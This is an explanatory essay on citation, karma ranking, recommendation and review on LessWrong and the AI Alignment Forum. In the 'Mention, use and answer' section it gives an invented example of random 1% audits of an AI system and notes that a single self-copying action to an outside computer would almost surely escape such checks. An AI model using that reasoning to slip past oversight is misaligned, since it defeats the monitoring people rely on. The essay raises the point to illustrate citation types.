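# Citation and follow-up in AI alignment forum writing

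## The forums, and what counts as a citation there

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and of what could go wrong if they don't. Much of the field's conceptual work, which consists of arguments rather than experiments, is published as posts on two connected websites: LessWrong, a public forum, and the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller one for researchers. Authors on both refer to earlier work mainly by hyperlink. Scholarly indexes count citations from the reference lists of papers, but few posts have such a list. The usual tools for tracing how research builds on earlier work therefore miss most of the references made on the forums.

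This matters because the forums are a major venue for the field. Eli Rose, who evaluated grants to the sites' operator for the funder Open Philanthropy, called the forums the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. The operator, a Berkeley nonprofit named Lightcone Infrastructure, quoted him in its December 2025 fundraising post, where it had an incentive to choose favorable remarks.

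### Two sites on one database

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009. According to LessWrong's FAQ, it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky had been writing almost daily essays on how to reason well. Reasoning is still the site's official subject, but the lead moderator explains in LessWrong's guide for new users that Yudkowsky started the site partly in the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI.

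The LessWrong team opened a test version of the Alignment Forum in July 2018 and launched the site that October, as a successor to the Agent Foundations Forum of about 2015. These dates come from *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. By the time of the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

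LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share their code and database. Anything that appears on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong automatically, but a member or administrator of the Alignment Forum has to promote a LessWrong post or comment before it appears there. LessWrong shows every comment on a post, while the Alignment Forum shows only the comments that members wrote or that somebody promoted, so a good objection from an outsider may be missing there.

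Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators read each new user's first post or comment before it goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. They list rejected content on a public page, without the username, so that others can check their decisions. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the volume of new content more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. In November 2025 the site carried 748 posts, about 212 of them by participants in a residency that required a blog post every day. Rules from early 2026 require users to put text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote into labelled blocks. LessWrong's announcement of those rules also extended automatic rejection to established users whose posts score too high on an AI-text detector.

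The AI Alignment Forum is much harder to join. It had between 50 and 100 members at launch, and the team gave the same range three years later. Working on alignment for a living isn't enough to get in. In a thread titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator explained that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people itself. Part of the reason is that members curate as well as write, since any of them can promote other people's work.

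Non-members can still submit posts to the AI Alignment Forum. Each post enters a review queue, and the forum promises a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the post. The post goes up on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever the outcome. This probably explains how several hundred people have contributed to a forum with at most a hundred members.

### Posts, comments, quick takes and sequences

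A post is the basic unit on both sites. It has its own title and page, and can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a journal article. Readers reply in comments underneath. Each comment has its own web address, so an author can link to one as easily as to a post, and some comments contain more argument than the post they respond to.

The short informal post, which users call a "shortform" or "quick take", falls between the two. When the team made it an official feature in 2019, LessWrong's *Shortform Beta Launch* described it as writing that is short or that took little time, including brainstorming and off-the-cuff thoughts. In the software, a quick take is a comment. Each user has one special post, such as *Owen's short-form blog* (2018), where only that user can start threads, and each quick take starts one. A count of posts alone therefore omits even widely read quick takes.

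A sequence is an ordered series of posts, used when an argument is too long for a single post or when later steps depend on earlier ones. Any LessWrong user can create one. The Alignment Forum opened with several sequences. In *Embedded Agency*, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote about agents that are part of the world they reason about. In *Value Learning*, Rohin Shah, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote and compiled posts on how a machine might learn what people want. The forum's team released about one instalment a day. Posts in a sequence link to one another, so we can learn little from those links about whether anyone else took up the idea.

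### Karma and pingbacks

The karma of a post or comment is the sum of its votes, with votes from users who have more karma counting for more. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score, which LessWrong shows next to the ordinary one, marked with the Greek letter omega. LessWrong orders its front page by karma and age, so karma has a large effect on which posts people read. It is a weaker guide to whether a post is right, because the LessWrong team asks people to vote up what they want to see more of, and a reader can want more of something without having checked it.

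A pingback is the site's automatic record that a later page links to a post. The site lists these pages at the foot of the post, each with its date and karma. When the feature was new, users had to opt in to see it. *Feature suggestion* describes finding two pingbacks by chance, because the site did not notify authors when someone linked to their work. At that stage the list covered only links from the same site. Today some LessWrong pages also list links from the EA Forum.

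By the middle of 2026, the list of pingbacks under LessWrong's policy on AI-written text had 39 entries, of which four were posts and 35 were comments. Some of the comments were under posts about male pattern baldness and protein intake. These were probably pointing out the rule to authors who had broken it, rather than developing the policy further. One comment dates from April 2023, about two years before the policy existed, so someone presumably added the link later.

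A policy page is an extreme case, and people link to research posts for better reasons, but the software records both kinds of link in the same way.

### A link beside a reference

Forum members talk about links as citations. In December 2023, a member of the LessWrong team counted pingbacks to find which posts other people had cited most, and reported the results in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. The comparison is reasonable in that a formal citation, meaning an entry in a paper's reference list that indexes can record and count, also points a reader from later work to earlier work, but links and formal citations differ in almost every other way.

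| | Hyperlink in a post | Entry in a paper's reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The post's author, who can add or remove it at any time | The paper's authors, sometimes because a reviewer or editor asked for it |
| What it must contain | A web address, behind any words the author likes | Usually the author, year, title and place of publication |
| Who records it | The forum's software, if the link leads to another post there | The publisher, and indexes such as Google Scholar or Web of Science |
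| Who can count it | Any reader, for one post; for the whole forum, someone who can query its data | Anyone who looks the paper up in an index |

The difference in the second row affects how easily a reader can identify and find a source. A reference still identifies a work after the web page has moved, but a link behind the word "here" identifies nothing once its address stops working. Even while the link works, a reader has to click it to find out whose idea is under discussion. But a link can be much more exact, because it can lead to one comment in a long argument, while a reference typically leads to a whole paper in which the reader has to find the passage.

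Both systems miss some references. A post that discusses "the shard theory people" without linking to any of their posts produces no pingback. Neither does a journal article that cites a forum post, because the forum's software can't detect the citation. A scholarly index often won't record a post's link to a paper, since it doesn't treat the post as a publication. Both counts can therefore easily miss work that moves between the forums and the journals.

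### Mention, use and answer

Even a perfect citation count would combine three separate questions: whether a post mentions earlier work, whether it uses that work, and whether any later work responds to the post.

An invented example shows the difference. A 2022 post called "Surprise Audits" argues that people can keep an AI system honest by checking a random 1% of its actions, because a system that misbehaves often will soon get caught. If it takes 300 bad actions, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

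A year later someone writes a post about training data. It opens with "Several people have proposed ways to supervise AI systems", where the word "proposed" links to "Surprise Audits". The post never returns to the subject. This citation is a mention, because the argument about training data would be the same without the link.

Another author takes the 1% figure and calculates how many people a company would have to employ to do the checking. That post uses the earlier one, because if the 1% is wrong, so is the staffing estimate. A critic points out that a single bad action might be enough, for instance if the system copies itself to a computer outside the company's control. A single action has a 99% chance of escaping a 1% check, so the scheme offers almost no protection in the case people worry about most. This objection is an answer to the original post because it gives the original author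 something to fix or concede.

These three posts look alike at the foot of "Surprise Audits", apart from their titles, dates and karma. The critic might not appear there at all, because the natural place for an objection is the post's own comment section, where a commenter has no need to link to the post. The use of an idea can also go unrecorded when the idea has become so familiar that authors rely on it without saying where it came from.

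LessWrong gives newcomers some reason to link. In the guide for new users, its lead moderator says that a first post is more likely to be accepted if its author clearly knows the earlier discussion and builds on it, and adds that links to other posts are good. This is sensible advice to use earlier work, but adding a link is much quicker than building an argument, so newcomers can link to posts without using them. Papers have the same problem, and some introductions cite a dozen references in their first sentence.

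The distinction matters most for conceptual work. When a researcher reports that a model behaved in a certain way, someone else can run the test again. There is no test to rerun when someone argues that a sufficiently capable system would hide its intentions, or that one definition of "agent" is better than another. Occasionally an author can turn such an argument into mathematics, and then others can check the proof. Mostly the only test is for other people to think the argument through, look for a step that fails and write down what they find. Follow-up, meaning later work that extends, tests, corrects or answers a post, is one of the few signs an outsider can see that this has happened.

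Nothing guarantees that a forum post will get follow-up. A journal editor asks particular people to review a paper. The Alignment Forum's founders, who preferred a forum to a journal, expected readers to do the reviewing through votes and discussion, and readers choose what to respond to. A conceptual post that gets no follow-up may have convinced everyone who read it, seemed too weak to spend an afternoon answering, or dropped off the front page before anyone likely to respond saw it.

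## How karma and age decide which posts are read

LessWrong's front page has a list called Latest, which orders posts by karma and age. A post near the top gets readers, some of whom vote, and their votes keep it there longer. The LessWrong team has noticed that people vote much less on older posts, so a post that drops down the list early has little chance to catch up.

### How much each vote counts

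The weight of a vote depends on how much karma the voter's own posts and comments have earned. A normal vote takes one click and counts for one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down gives a strong vote, where the differences are much larger. In the site's guide to vote strength, jimrandomh and others list 16 levels, including these:

| Voter's karma | Points from a strong vote |
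|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Vote strength grows roughly logarithmically with karma, so a strong vote from a user with 100,000 karma counts only about twice as much as one from a user with 1,000. Still, one strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma counts as much as normal votes from ten newcomers. A post with 40 karma could therefore have upvotes from 40 people or from only four. Readers can hover over the score to see the number of votes.

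LessWrong says it weights votes so that users who have earned the community's trust have more influence than people who have just signed up. Users of the EA Forum, which has a similar system, have argued about whether this is wise. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that it lets a fairly small group influence which threads everyone else sees, and that this makes groupthink worse. Its author's own strong vote was worth five points, and nearly six, after fewer than a dozen top-level posts. A defender of the system replied that karma is a decent guide to good judgment, and that strong downvotes rarely bury good posts. Measuring how often heavy votes change what other people read would require the voting records.

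When someone with Alignment Forum voting rights votes on a shared post, both its Alignment Forum score and its ordinary LessWrong score change. Everyone else's vote changes only the ordinary score, which LessWrong uses for Latest. A technical post that alignment researchers admire therefore competes for space on LessWrong with posts that any reader can enjoy.

The EA Forum's team thinks this kind of competition distorts karma. *Follow and filter topics and an update to the community* argues that posts about the effective altruism community get artificially high karma because everyone can understand them, and that this karma keeps them at the top. Conceptual alignment posts may well suffer from the same problem, since many are hard to judge without reading several earlier posts.

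### From karma to a place on the list

Moderators class each new post as a Frontpage post or a Personal blogpost, and the Latest ranking shows only Frontpage posts unless the reader changes a setting. A Frontpage post must be relevant to the site's main interests, not depend on recent events, and be written to explain rather than persuade. An essay on how agents form goals should qualify easily, but AI news often doesn't. One author of AI safety resource lists, who has repeatedly asked moderators to reconsider, guessed that a post kept off the front page gets about half the karma it otherwise would.

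A post can also lose some of its best hours while it waits for the moderators' decision. Counting its age from approval would avoid this, but would give posts an advantage if the decision was slow. A member of the LessWrong team pointed out that readers who have switched on Personal blogposts would vote during the wait, so the post would already have their karma when its age began to count.

The site then adjusts for subject. Readers can tell it to treat all posts with a certain tag as if they had more or less karma. LessWrong's default adjustments favor posts about rationality and "world modeling" (how the world works). According to a footnote to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, the team introduced these defaults when AI content seemed likely to crowd out everything else. An alignment post without either tag therefore ranks below an essay on reasoning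 with the same karma and age.

The EA Forum runs on the same code as LessWrong and has published the size of its adjustments. Following a topic there adds the equivalent of 25 karma to its posts, and choosing to see less of it takes away 50%. If LessWrong's default boost were also 25 points, a rationality essay with 40 karma would rank above an equally old alignment post with 60. A fixed bonus matters most to posts with little karma, since 25 points doubles a score of 25 but adds only 8% to a score of 300. The EA Forum used to take 25 points off posts about the community, but the team switched to a percentage because the deduction mattered less as karma rose across the site.

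With these adjustments made, the site calculates a score for each post and puts the highest first:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

Age is in hours. The constant b keeps the score of a brand-new post from approaching infinity, and the exponent a, which programmers call "gravity", controls how heavily age counts against a post.

This is nearly the formula of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, though LessWrong describes it as the same. Ken Shirriff's *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives the Hacker News formula as (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age + 2)^1.8, multiplied by any penalties. LessWrong's formula has no exponent on karma, so doubling a post's karma doubles its score, while doubling the votes on Hacker News raises the score by only about 74%.

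Shirriff also found that the formula didn't fully explain the front page, after recording the top 60 stories every minute for several days and comparing their order with their calculated scores. About 20% of front-page stories ranked lower than their scores implied because Hacker News was penalizing them. Some came from websites that it marked down automatically, and others had set off long arguments in the comments. LessWrong has disclosed its tag adjustments, but the Hacker News case is a reason not to assume that any published formula is complete.

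### A worked example

LessWrong's published formula doesn't give values for a and b. The site's code is public, but the values in it may not be the ones in use, because most of the configuration is in a database, according to the developers' guide to *Forum Magnum*, the software that LessWrong and the EA Forum share. The example below uses Hacker News's constants, b = 2 hours and a = 1.8, which may differ from LessWrong's.

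Suppose one post is 12 hours old and has 60 karma. Adding two hours to its age gives 14, and 14^1.8 is about 115.6, so the post scores 60 / 115.6, or about 0.519. Another post is seven days (168 hours) old and has 300 karma. Adding two hours gives 170, and 170^1.8 is about 10,347, so this post scores 300 / 10,347, or about 0.029. The newer post scores about 18 times as high with a fifth of the karma.

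A smaller exponent narrows the gap. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) describes an older version of the Hacker News code that used 1.4. With that exponent, the newer post scores 1.49 and the older one 0.226, so the ratio falls from 18 to about 6.6. The week-old post would rank higher only if the exponent were below roughly 0.64.

The same arithmetic gives the karma that an older post needs to tie with the 12-hour-old post:

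| Age of the older post | Karma needed if a = 1.8 | Karma needed if a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 183 | 143 |
| 2 days | 593 | 357 |
| 3 days | 1,202 | 617 |
| 7 days | 5,369 | 1,978 |

Under either exponent, less than two days after publication, a post with 300 karma (a lot for a technical argument) ranks below a moderately popular new one.

If a is greater than 1, a post's score eventually falls even if it keeps gaining votes at a constant rate. A post that gains r points every hour has a karma of r × age and a score of r × age / (age + b)^a, and the denominator eventually grows faster than the numerator. The score peaks at an age of b / (a − 1) hours, which is two and a half hours with the Hacker News constants and five hours if a is 1.4 instead. This age doesn't depend on r. Real posts will often peak sooner, because votes tend to slow down. Shirriff found that Hacker News stories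 got many of their votes in the first hour or two.

The formula also penalizes posts that start badly. A post with zero karma scores zero however new it is. A single strong downvote can push a new post with only a point or two below every post with positive karma.

### The case for and against a shared list of recent posts

The LessWrong team has criticized its own ranking. The site is supposed to be timeless, but its main list shows little except recent writing. When the team began to test alternatives, it argued that the ranking gives people a strong incentive to keep discussing whatever is newest. It also thought it extremely unlikely that the most important posts for a new reader all came from the past week or two. The problem gets worse every year because older posts make up a growing share of the site's best material.

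Late replies also get less attention. In the comments on LessWrong's FAQ, one user complained that it is hardly worth commenting on a post after the main rush of readers. Fewer people visit by then, and those who do mostly see the early comments that have already collected votes. LessWrong partly makes up for this with Recent Discussion, a feed that shows new comments in chronological order, but a member of the team described it as a firehose with a lot of uninteresting material. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a six-month-old argument may do better to write a new post and link to the old one.

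The team has also made a good case for the shared list. If everyone sees the same new posts, an author can assume that most regular readers have at least noticed the title of the one under discussion. The team compared this to a community reading the same newspaper. Comments also gather under a few posts, where people can answer each other, and voters know what their votes will do. Authors get predictable visibility. One team member remarked that with personalized recommendations, an author no longer knows when, where or to whom a post will appear. Some users also distrusted such recommendations, and one didn't want more selection effects that nobody could inspect.

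Both sides have a point, because they are largely talking about different readers. A shared list helps an author who wants objections this week, but it does little for a researcher who starts work on the same problem next year and would have to know the post exists to look for it. The team compromised with the Enriched list, which combines Latest with personalized recommendations, and kept Latest as a separate tab.

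### The first few hours

Since the formula favors posts that collect karma quickly, a post's visibility depends heavily on how many people open it soon after it goes up. One LessWrong author worried that a long, careful post had received little attention because it appeared at the wrong time of day. A moderator disagreed and blamed the opening, which didn't make clear why anyone should read on. In the moderator's view, titles and first paragraphs largely determine how much attention a post gets at first. Good posts with weak openings still find readers, but more slowly, by word of mouth. The moderator was sad about this but had no better system to offer.

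This opinion deserves some weight because moderators have access to the site's data and see a great many posts, though it was a remark in a comment thread and came with no figures. It fits with what happened when the team tried recommendation software designed to maximize clicks. The software showed people the most clickbait-like posts, and votes didn't correct the problem because readers voted for those posts too. An alignment researcher would probably get more readers for the same argument with the title "Surprise Audits" than with "A Bound on Detection Probability under Random Oversight".

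Lizka and Ben, who worked on the EA Forum, acknowledged that "pretty random factors" can also affect a post's karma. *Sort forum posts by*, another EA Forum post, explains how a little luck could grow into a large advantage. Readers may take high karma as a sign of quality, and a post with high karma stays visible for longer. If two equally good posts go up together and one has 100 karma early on while the other has 1, the first will probably gain far more before both drop off the front page.

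The group Social Protocols describes the same loop on Hacker News, where a few early votes can lift a story onto the front page, which brings it more votes. The group cites the very different vote totals that identical stories get when people submit them more than once. This comparison is useful because it holds the story constant, but the time of day and the competing stories still vary, so it can't isolate the effect of early votes.

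### Evidence from experiments elsewhere

No known experiment on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum has measured how a post's rank affects its later use. Comparing high-ranked with low-ranked posts wouldn't isolate that effect, because good posts get more votes and would probably get more links whatever their rank. The best evidence comes from places where chance, or something close to it, decided what people saw first.

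Asif-ul Haque and Paul Ginsparg found one such place in arXiv, the site where physicists share papers before journals publish them. Their 2009 paper, *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, studied the site's daily announcements, which listed new papers in order of submission. An author could aim for first place by submitting just after the daily deadline, so Haque and Ginsparg looked separately at papers that arrived later and came first only because nobody else had submitted sooner. They compared these papers' median citations over the following years with those of papers lower on the list.

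| Field | Citation advantage, all papers in first place | Citation advantage, papers there by accident | Early download advantage, papers there by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 46% |

The first two columns probably differ because of the authors who aimed for the top, who may have had better papers or promoted them harder. The accidental group therefore gives a better estimate of the effect of position, but Haque and Ginsparg didn't assign places at random, so some hidden difference could remain. In a second paper, in 2010, they found that high-energy physics papers near the end of the list also did better than those in the middle.

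Economists later found a similar effect where the order was closer to random. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Daniel Feenberg, Ina Ganguli, Patrick Gaulé and Jonathan Gruber studied the weekly email in which the US National Bureau of Economic Research announces its working papers. They report that the paper listed first was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years. Among the other papers, those listed lower got fewer views and downloads, but not clearly fewer citations.

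These studies are close to the forum case because specialists scanned a list of new work, and a brief difference in position still affected what they cited years later. The percentages don't transfer, because a paper's place on either list was fixed, while a LessWrong post moves as votes come in. A referee may also tell a physicist about relevant work they left out, but a forum author usually won't hear about it, which could make exposure matter more on the forums.

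In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of early votes directly, using 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site. They randomly gave about 4% of the comments an initial upvote and about 2% an initial downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and upvoted comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Later readers cancelled out the effect of the downvotes. The upvote raised the scores of comments on politics and business, but had no detectable effect on those about economics or information technology.

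*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger, 2017) reports similar tests on Reddit with different results. A random upvote raised posts' final scores by 11% on average but had no effect on comments' scores. A random downvote lowered posts' scores by 5% and comments' scores by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor had seen.

Reddit is a reasonable comparison because the first version of LessWrong was a modified copy of Reddit's code. Given the two experiments, early votes probably have some effect on LessWrong, but the size of that effect is uncertain. LessWrong readers might be less influenced by scores than Reddit readers, or more influenced because they know the scores reflect the opinions of respected users. A single strong vote on LessWrong can also be worth up to 16 points, a much bigger change than either experiment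 made.

Both experiments measured scores, and a higher score doesn't guarantee that anyone will link to the post. It does keep the post on the list a little longer. With the Hacker News constants, a day-old post with 25% more karma keeps its place for about three and a half hours longer. It would need roughly twice the karma to stay for an extra 12 hours.

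## How older posts are brought back to readers

A few days after publication, most LessWrong posts are too far down the Latest ranking for readers to find by scrolling. After that, software or another person has to direct new readers to them.

### Recommendations from the archive

In 2019 LessWrong added a home page section called From the Archives, which showed logged-in readers three randomly chosen old posts they hadn't read. *Recommendation Features on LessWrong* (2019) explains that the archives held many good ideas that nobody had discussed lately, and that the team hoped readers would build on them in new writing.

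A post needed a score of at least 50 to qualify. Moderators also removed posts that had aged badly, such as conference announcements and reports of studies that later failed to replicate. A post's chance of appearing was proportional to the cube of its score, so a post with 100 points was eight times as likely to appear as one with 50, and a post with 200 points was 64 times as likely. A team member guessed that about 3,000 posts remained after the removals. If all of them had been equally likely to appear, each would have come up about once in every 1,000 page loads.

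This rule made early luck matter even more, and the team acknowledged that each recommendation would bring votes that made further recommendations more likely. One reader added that posts from before the site's relaunch had much less karma on average, so a score of 50 meant something different in 2010 than in 2019.

Even when the feature found a good post, it wasn't obvious what the reader should do next. One user got a seven-year-old post about preserving brains and thought about writing a comment on what had happened since. But that would have taken some research, the user wasn't sure the answer mattered, and other readers might not have seen the comment anyway. Several people suggested showing everyone the same old posts at about the same time, so a discussion could start. This was hard to combine with a feature that picked different posts on every page load, and someone proposed favoring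 old posts with recent comments instead.

Another user wanted the failed studies back in, with a note on each, so that readers could see how a popular post had turned out to be wrong. A member of the team was reluctant to put notices on other people's work, and expected that a correction in the comments would be too far down for most readers to see. Five years later, a reader made the same complaint about very old posts, where the site sorts comments oldest first. This order keeps conversations readable if they took place before the site had threads, but it puts any later correction at the bottom. Readers who follow a recommendation to an old post can therefore miss the best reply to its argument.

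### Enriched and the feed

In June 2024 LessWrong made the Enriched list the default for logged-in users. Half of its posts come from Latest and half from a recommendation engine. According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* (2024), the engine came from an outside company, Recombee, so the team knew what data went in but not how the engine used them. The team sent it data on whether each reader clicked on a post, scrolled as far as the comments, and voted.

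In an early test, randomly chosen users clicked on 20–30% more posts than a control group did, but only because the engine was serving clickbait. The team then made two changes. It rotated the recommendations so that the same few stopped coming back, and it set quotas by age:

| Age of post | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Over a year | 50% |
| 30 to 365 days | 30% |
| Under 30 days | 20% |

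The quotas reduced the gain in clicks, which the team thought was obviously worth it. They still leave little room for older posts. One user counted 15 rows on the front page, which would mean seven or eight recommendations. About four of those would be more than a year old, chosen for each reader from over a decade of posts.

Readers voted on older posts too rarely for the team to tell whether they valued the posts less or just saw little point in voting so late. The team therefore judged the engine by clicks and by looking through its choices. The developer gave it 7 out of 10 for the quality of posts and 6 out of 10 for personalization. The best results came from reminding readers of posts they had once opened without reaching the comments. Readers clicked on about 10% of these recommendations, compared with about 4% of others.

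One longtime user went back to Latest, and said that an old post should reappear because people were discussing it in an interesting way, not because they were clicking on it. A developer replied that active discussion didn't seem to affect the recommendations much. This is a weakness for conceptual work, because a new objection to a three-year-old argument is one of the best reasons to show people that argument again.

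The team has since built a scrolling feed that mixes posts with comments and takes some of its suggestions from the same engine. At first it was an optional replacement for Recent Discussion. By around March 2026 it was probably on the front page for at least some people, because visitors who opened the site around then got a strange browser message, which a developer in *lilkim2025's Shortform* (2025) traced to a broken image in a post in the feed. It is unclear how much of the Enriched list remains alongside the feed in late 2026.

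Post pages also recommend other posts. In November 2026, the page for *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a collection of quick takes, had two headings above its comments, one for more posts by the same author and one for "Curated and popular this week". Readers can find the author's older work through the first, while the second directs people who have just finished an old post to new ones.

### The Annual Review

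Readers see old posts through recommendations and judge them in the Annual Review. LessWrong's page on the Review calls it "kind of like our site's peer review process", though posts have been public for about a year or more before reviewing starts. The first Review, in late 2019, covered posts from 2018.

*Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), which opened the latest Review, argues that LessWrong needs a way to check whether posts still make sense after the excitement has worn off. Experiments help only to a limited extent, because even when they are easy to run on AI models, the results may reveal little about the larger questions behind the work. The argument carries some weight because it comes from one of the team's more skeptical members, who admitted that the team argues every year about whether the Review is worth the time.

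The LessWrong Review takes about two months. In the first two weeks, people nominate posts with preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. The next four weeks are for reviews, which are special comments that evaluate a post. Anyone can write one, even the post's author. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote, which lasts two weeks. New users can't vote. In the Review of 2023 posts, only users who had opened their accounts before 2023 could vote, according to *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024).

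The team asks reviewers to tell voters something they don't already know. "This post is great" doesn't help much. It is better to say that you sent the post to seven people and it helped them understand a particular idea, or that it changed your plans in a particular way. Such reviews are a rare record of how people use posts, because someone whose plans changed after reading a post may never write anything that links to it.

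Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes cost disproportionately more. The published prices fit the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n:

| Strength of vote | Cost in points | Votes that 500 points buy | Their total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 9 | 45 | 11 | 99 |

The point system encourages people to spread their votes across posts. One voter complained that very active users had extra influence because only they had read enough posts to spend all 500 points. Karma also increases a user's influence, because the site multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. A vote of strength 9 counts as 90 from a user with 25,000 karma and as 9 from a user with none. The Review gives posts a second chance, but many of the people who most influenced their original karma also have the most influence in the Review.

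The latest completed Review covered posts from 2024. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) gives these figures:

| Stage | Posts | Share of 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Best of LessWrong | 50 | 1.0% |

Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, of whom 135 cast six or more votes. This is a small group for nearly 5,000 posts, and only some of its members can judge technical work. One participant in an earlier Review said much of the AI material was too technical to vote on with any confidence. Coverage can also depend on one or two people. The results post singled out Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, partly because she reviewed different kinds of posts from those other reviewers tended to choose.

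Nominations have grown much faster than the time people have for reviewing. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) counted 339 nominated posts, up from 291 the year before, and there were about twice as many for 2024. In January 2026 the team extended the discussion phase because it thought even the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* (2026) asked especially for critical reviews. It said authors would ideally correct notable errors as a result of the Review, but people often disagree about what counts as an error.

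The team's solution is to show the disagreement. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced a permanent place on the site for the top 50 posts of every Review, sorted into six "books", including AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety. When the site features a winner, it can show one line from a review with at least 10 karma. For example, the entry for a leading post on AI control (using AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave) includes a line from a critical review by John Wentworth. This entry shows readers the old argument and a reply to it together, which neither recommendation system did.

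Critics say that the Review is still badly designed for finding mistakes. One commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* pointed out that it selects posts people still like, whereas a real test would identify popular posts that had turned out to be false. The commenter suggested a separate vote on the worst of these, but admitted that it could get unpleasant. A defender replied that you can already compare the posts with the most karma to the Review's results and see which ones dropped out. This comparison would be easy, but it wouldn't distinguish posts that people had come to reject from posts that nobody remembered to nominate.

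The rules also discourage some criticism. A post needs one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review helps the post qualify. The critic could wait for someone else to praise it, but that means checking back for a month. One user proposed that critical reviews shouldn't count toward the requirement. This would fix only part of the problem, because any new review puts the post back on the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

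### A review for alignment

Alignment posts do well in the Annual Review. The first six posts on the 2022 nomination list were about AI, and 88 of the 291 posts nominated the year before were about alignment. In January 2023, a member of the LessWrong team tried to use this to give the field the review process many researchers had asked for. *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023) invited them to start by reviewing nominated alignment posts. The team member had hesitated to create anything more official because alignment researchers didn't share standards of quality.

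Rohin Shah, who had compiled the *Value Learning* sequence, doubted that reviews would work. He thought that a lot of alignment writing was confused or stated its points without arguing for them, and that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. He wanted reviewers to examine the details closely, but expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, agreed.

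A commenter replied that reviewers can help without being better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted this and called his original claim overstated, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. A second reader helps with almost any kind of writing for the reason the commenter gave, but only if they go through the argument step by step, and in Shah's experience forum commenters rarely did.

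Someone from the LessWrong team argued that a single thoughtful review is useful even if few others take part, and that reviewing could grow from year to year. The Review could also record any disagreement among researchers about the most admired posts. Shah answered that everyone already knew the field was divided. He reviewed other people's work but usually sent his comments to the authors privately. Making them public might take ten times as much effort, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

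If other researchers do the same, much of the field's most careful follow-up never appears on the forums. Timing may also be part of the problem. The same team member suggested that a detailed review helps most soon after publication, while a post's importance is better judged a couple of years later. The Annual Review comes too late for the detailed reviews that Shah thought were missing.

### Curation, tags and reading lists

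Moderators also curate posts they think deserve more readers, and a podcast of curated posts has run since 2022. In the discussion of the alignment review, one commenter complained that posts are curated soon after publication or not at all, and that the choice depends on the quick judgment of a few moderators. Curation keeps a good new post in view for longer, but it rarely brings back one that everybody missed.

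The commenter wanted the front page to show the posts that had received the most links in the last few months. This would help a post whose argument people suddenly started using three years after it appeared, as long as they linked to it, but it wouldn't help a post that nobody had found.

Tags help readers who know what subject they want. Each tag has its own page, with a list of posts and usually a short description that users can edit like a wiki. LessWrong began adding many more tags in April 2020, asked users for help in July, and celebrated "100%" progress in August. In September it began replacing its old wiki with these pages.

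On the page about the Annual Review, the text is more out of date than the list of posts below it. The text was last edited in January 2026, but one sentence gives results only up to 2021, and the table below that sentence stops at the Review of 2023 posts. The list includes the 2024 results, which were published three weeks after the last edit. A new post joins the list as soon as someone tags it, but a volunteer has to rewrite the text. Newcomers could learn from the text, rather than the list, which posts matter and which ones later work has overturned.

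A broad tag has a different problem, which is that it groups posts with little in common. LessWrong's *Site Meta* page covers everything about running the two forums, so it lists the announcement of the Enriched list among bug reports, April Fools' jokes and a post called "Test post". It also lists a 2023 post by a user who wanted help finding something they had once read. Another user asked in 2024 whether there was a big dictionary of the site's jargon. Tags could not have helped either of them much, because tags are most useful to people who already know the community's terms.

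Users can make a sequence from other people's posts, so a researcher could turn ten scattered arguments into a course, with each post linking to the next. In 2019 the team added a Continue Reading section, which suggested the first unread post in any sequence that a reader had started. Some people complained about suggestions from sequences where they had only glanced at a post or two, or had deliberately started in the middle. A team member later said the feature had not been very successful but deserved more attempts.

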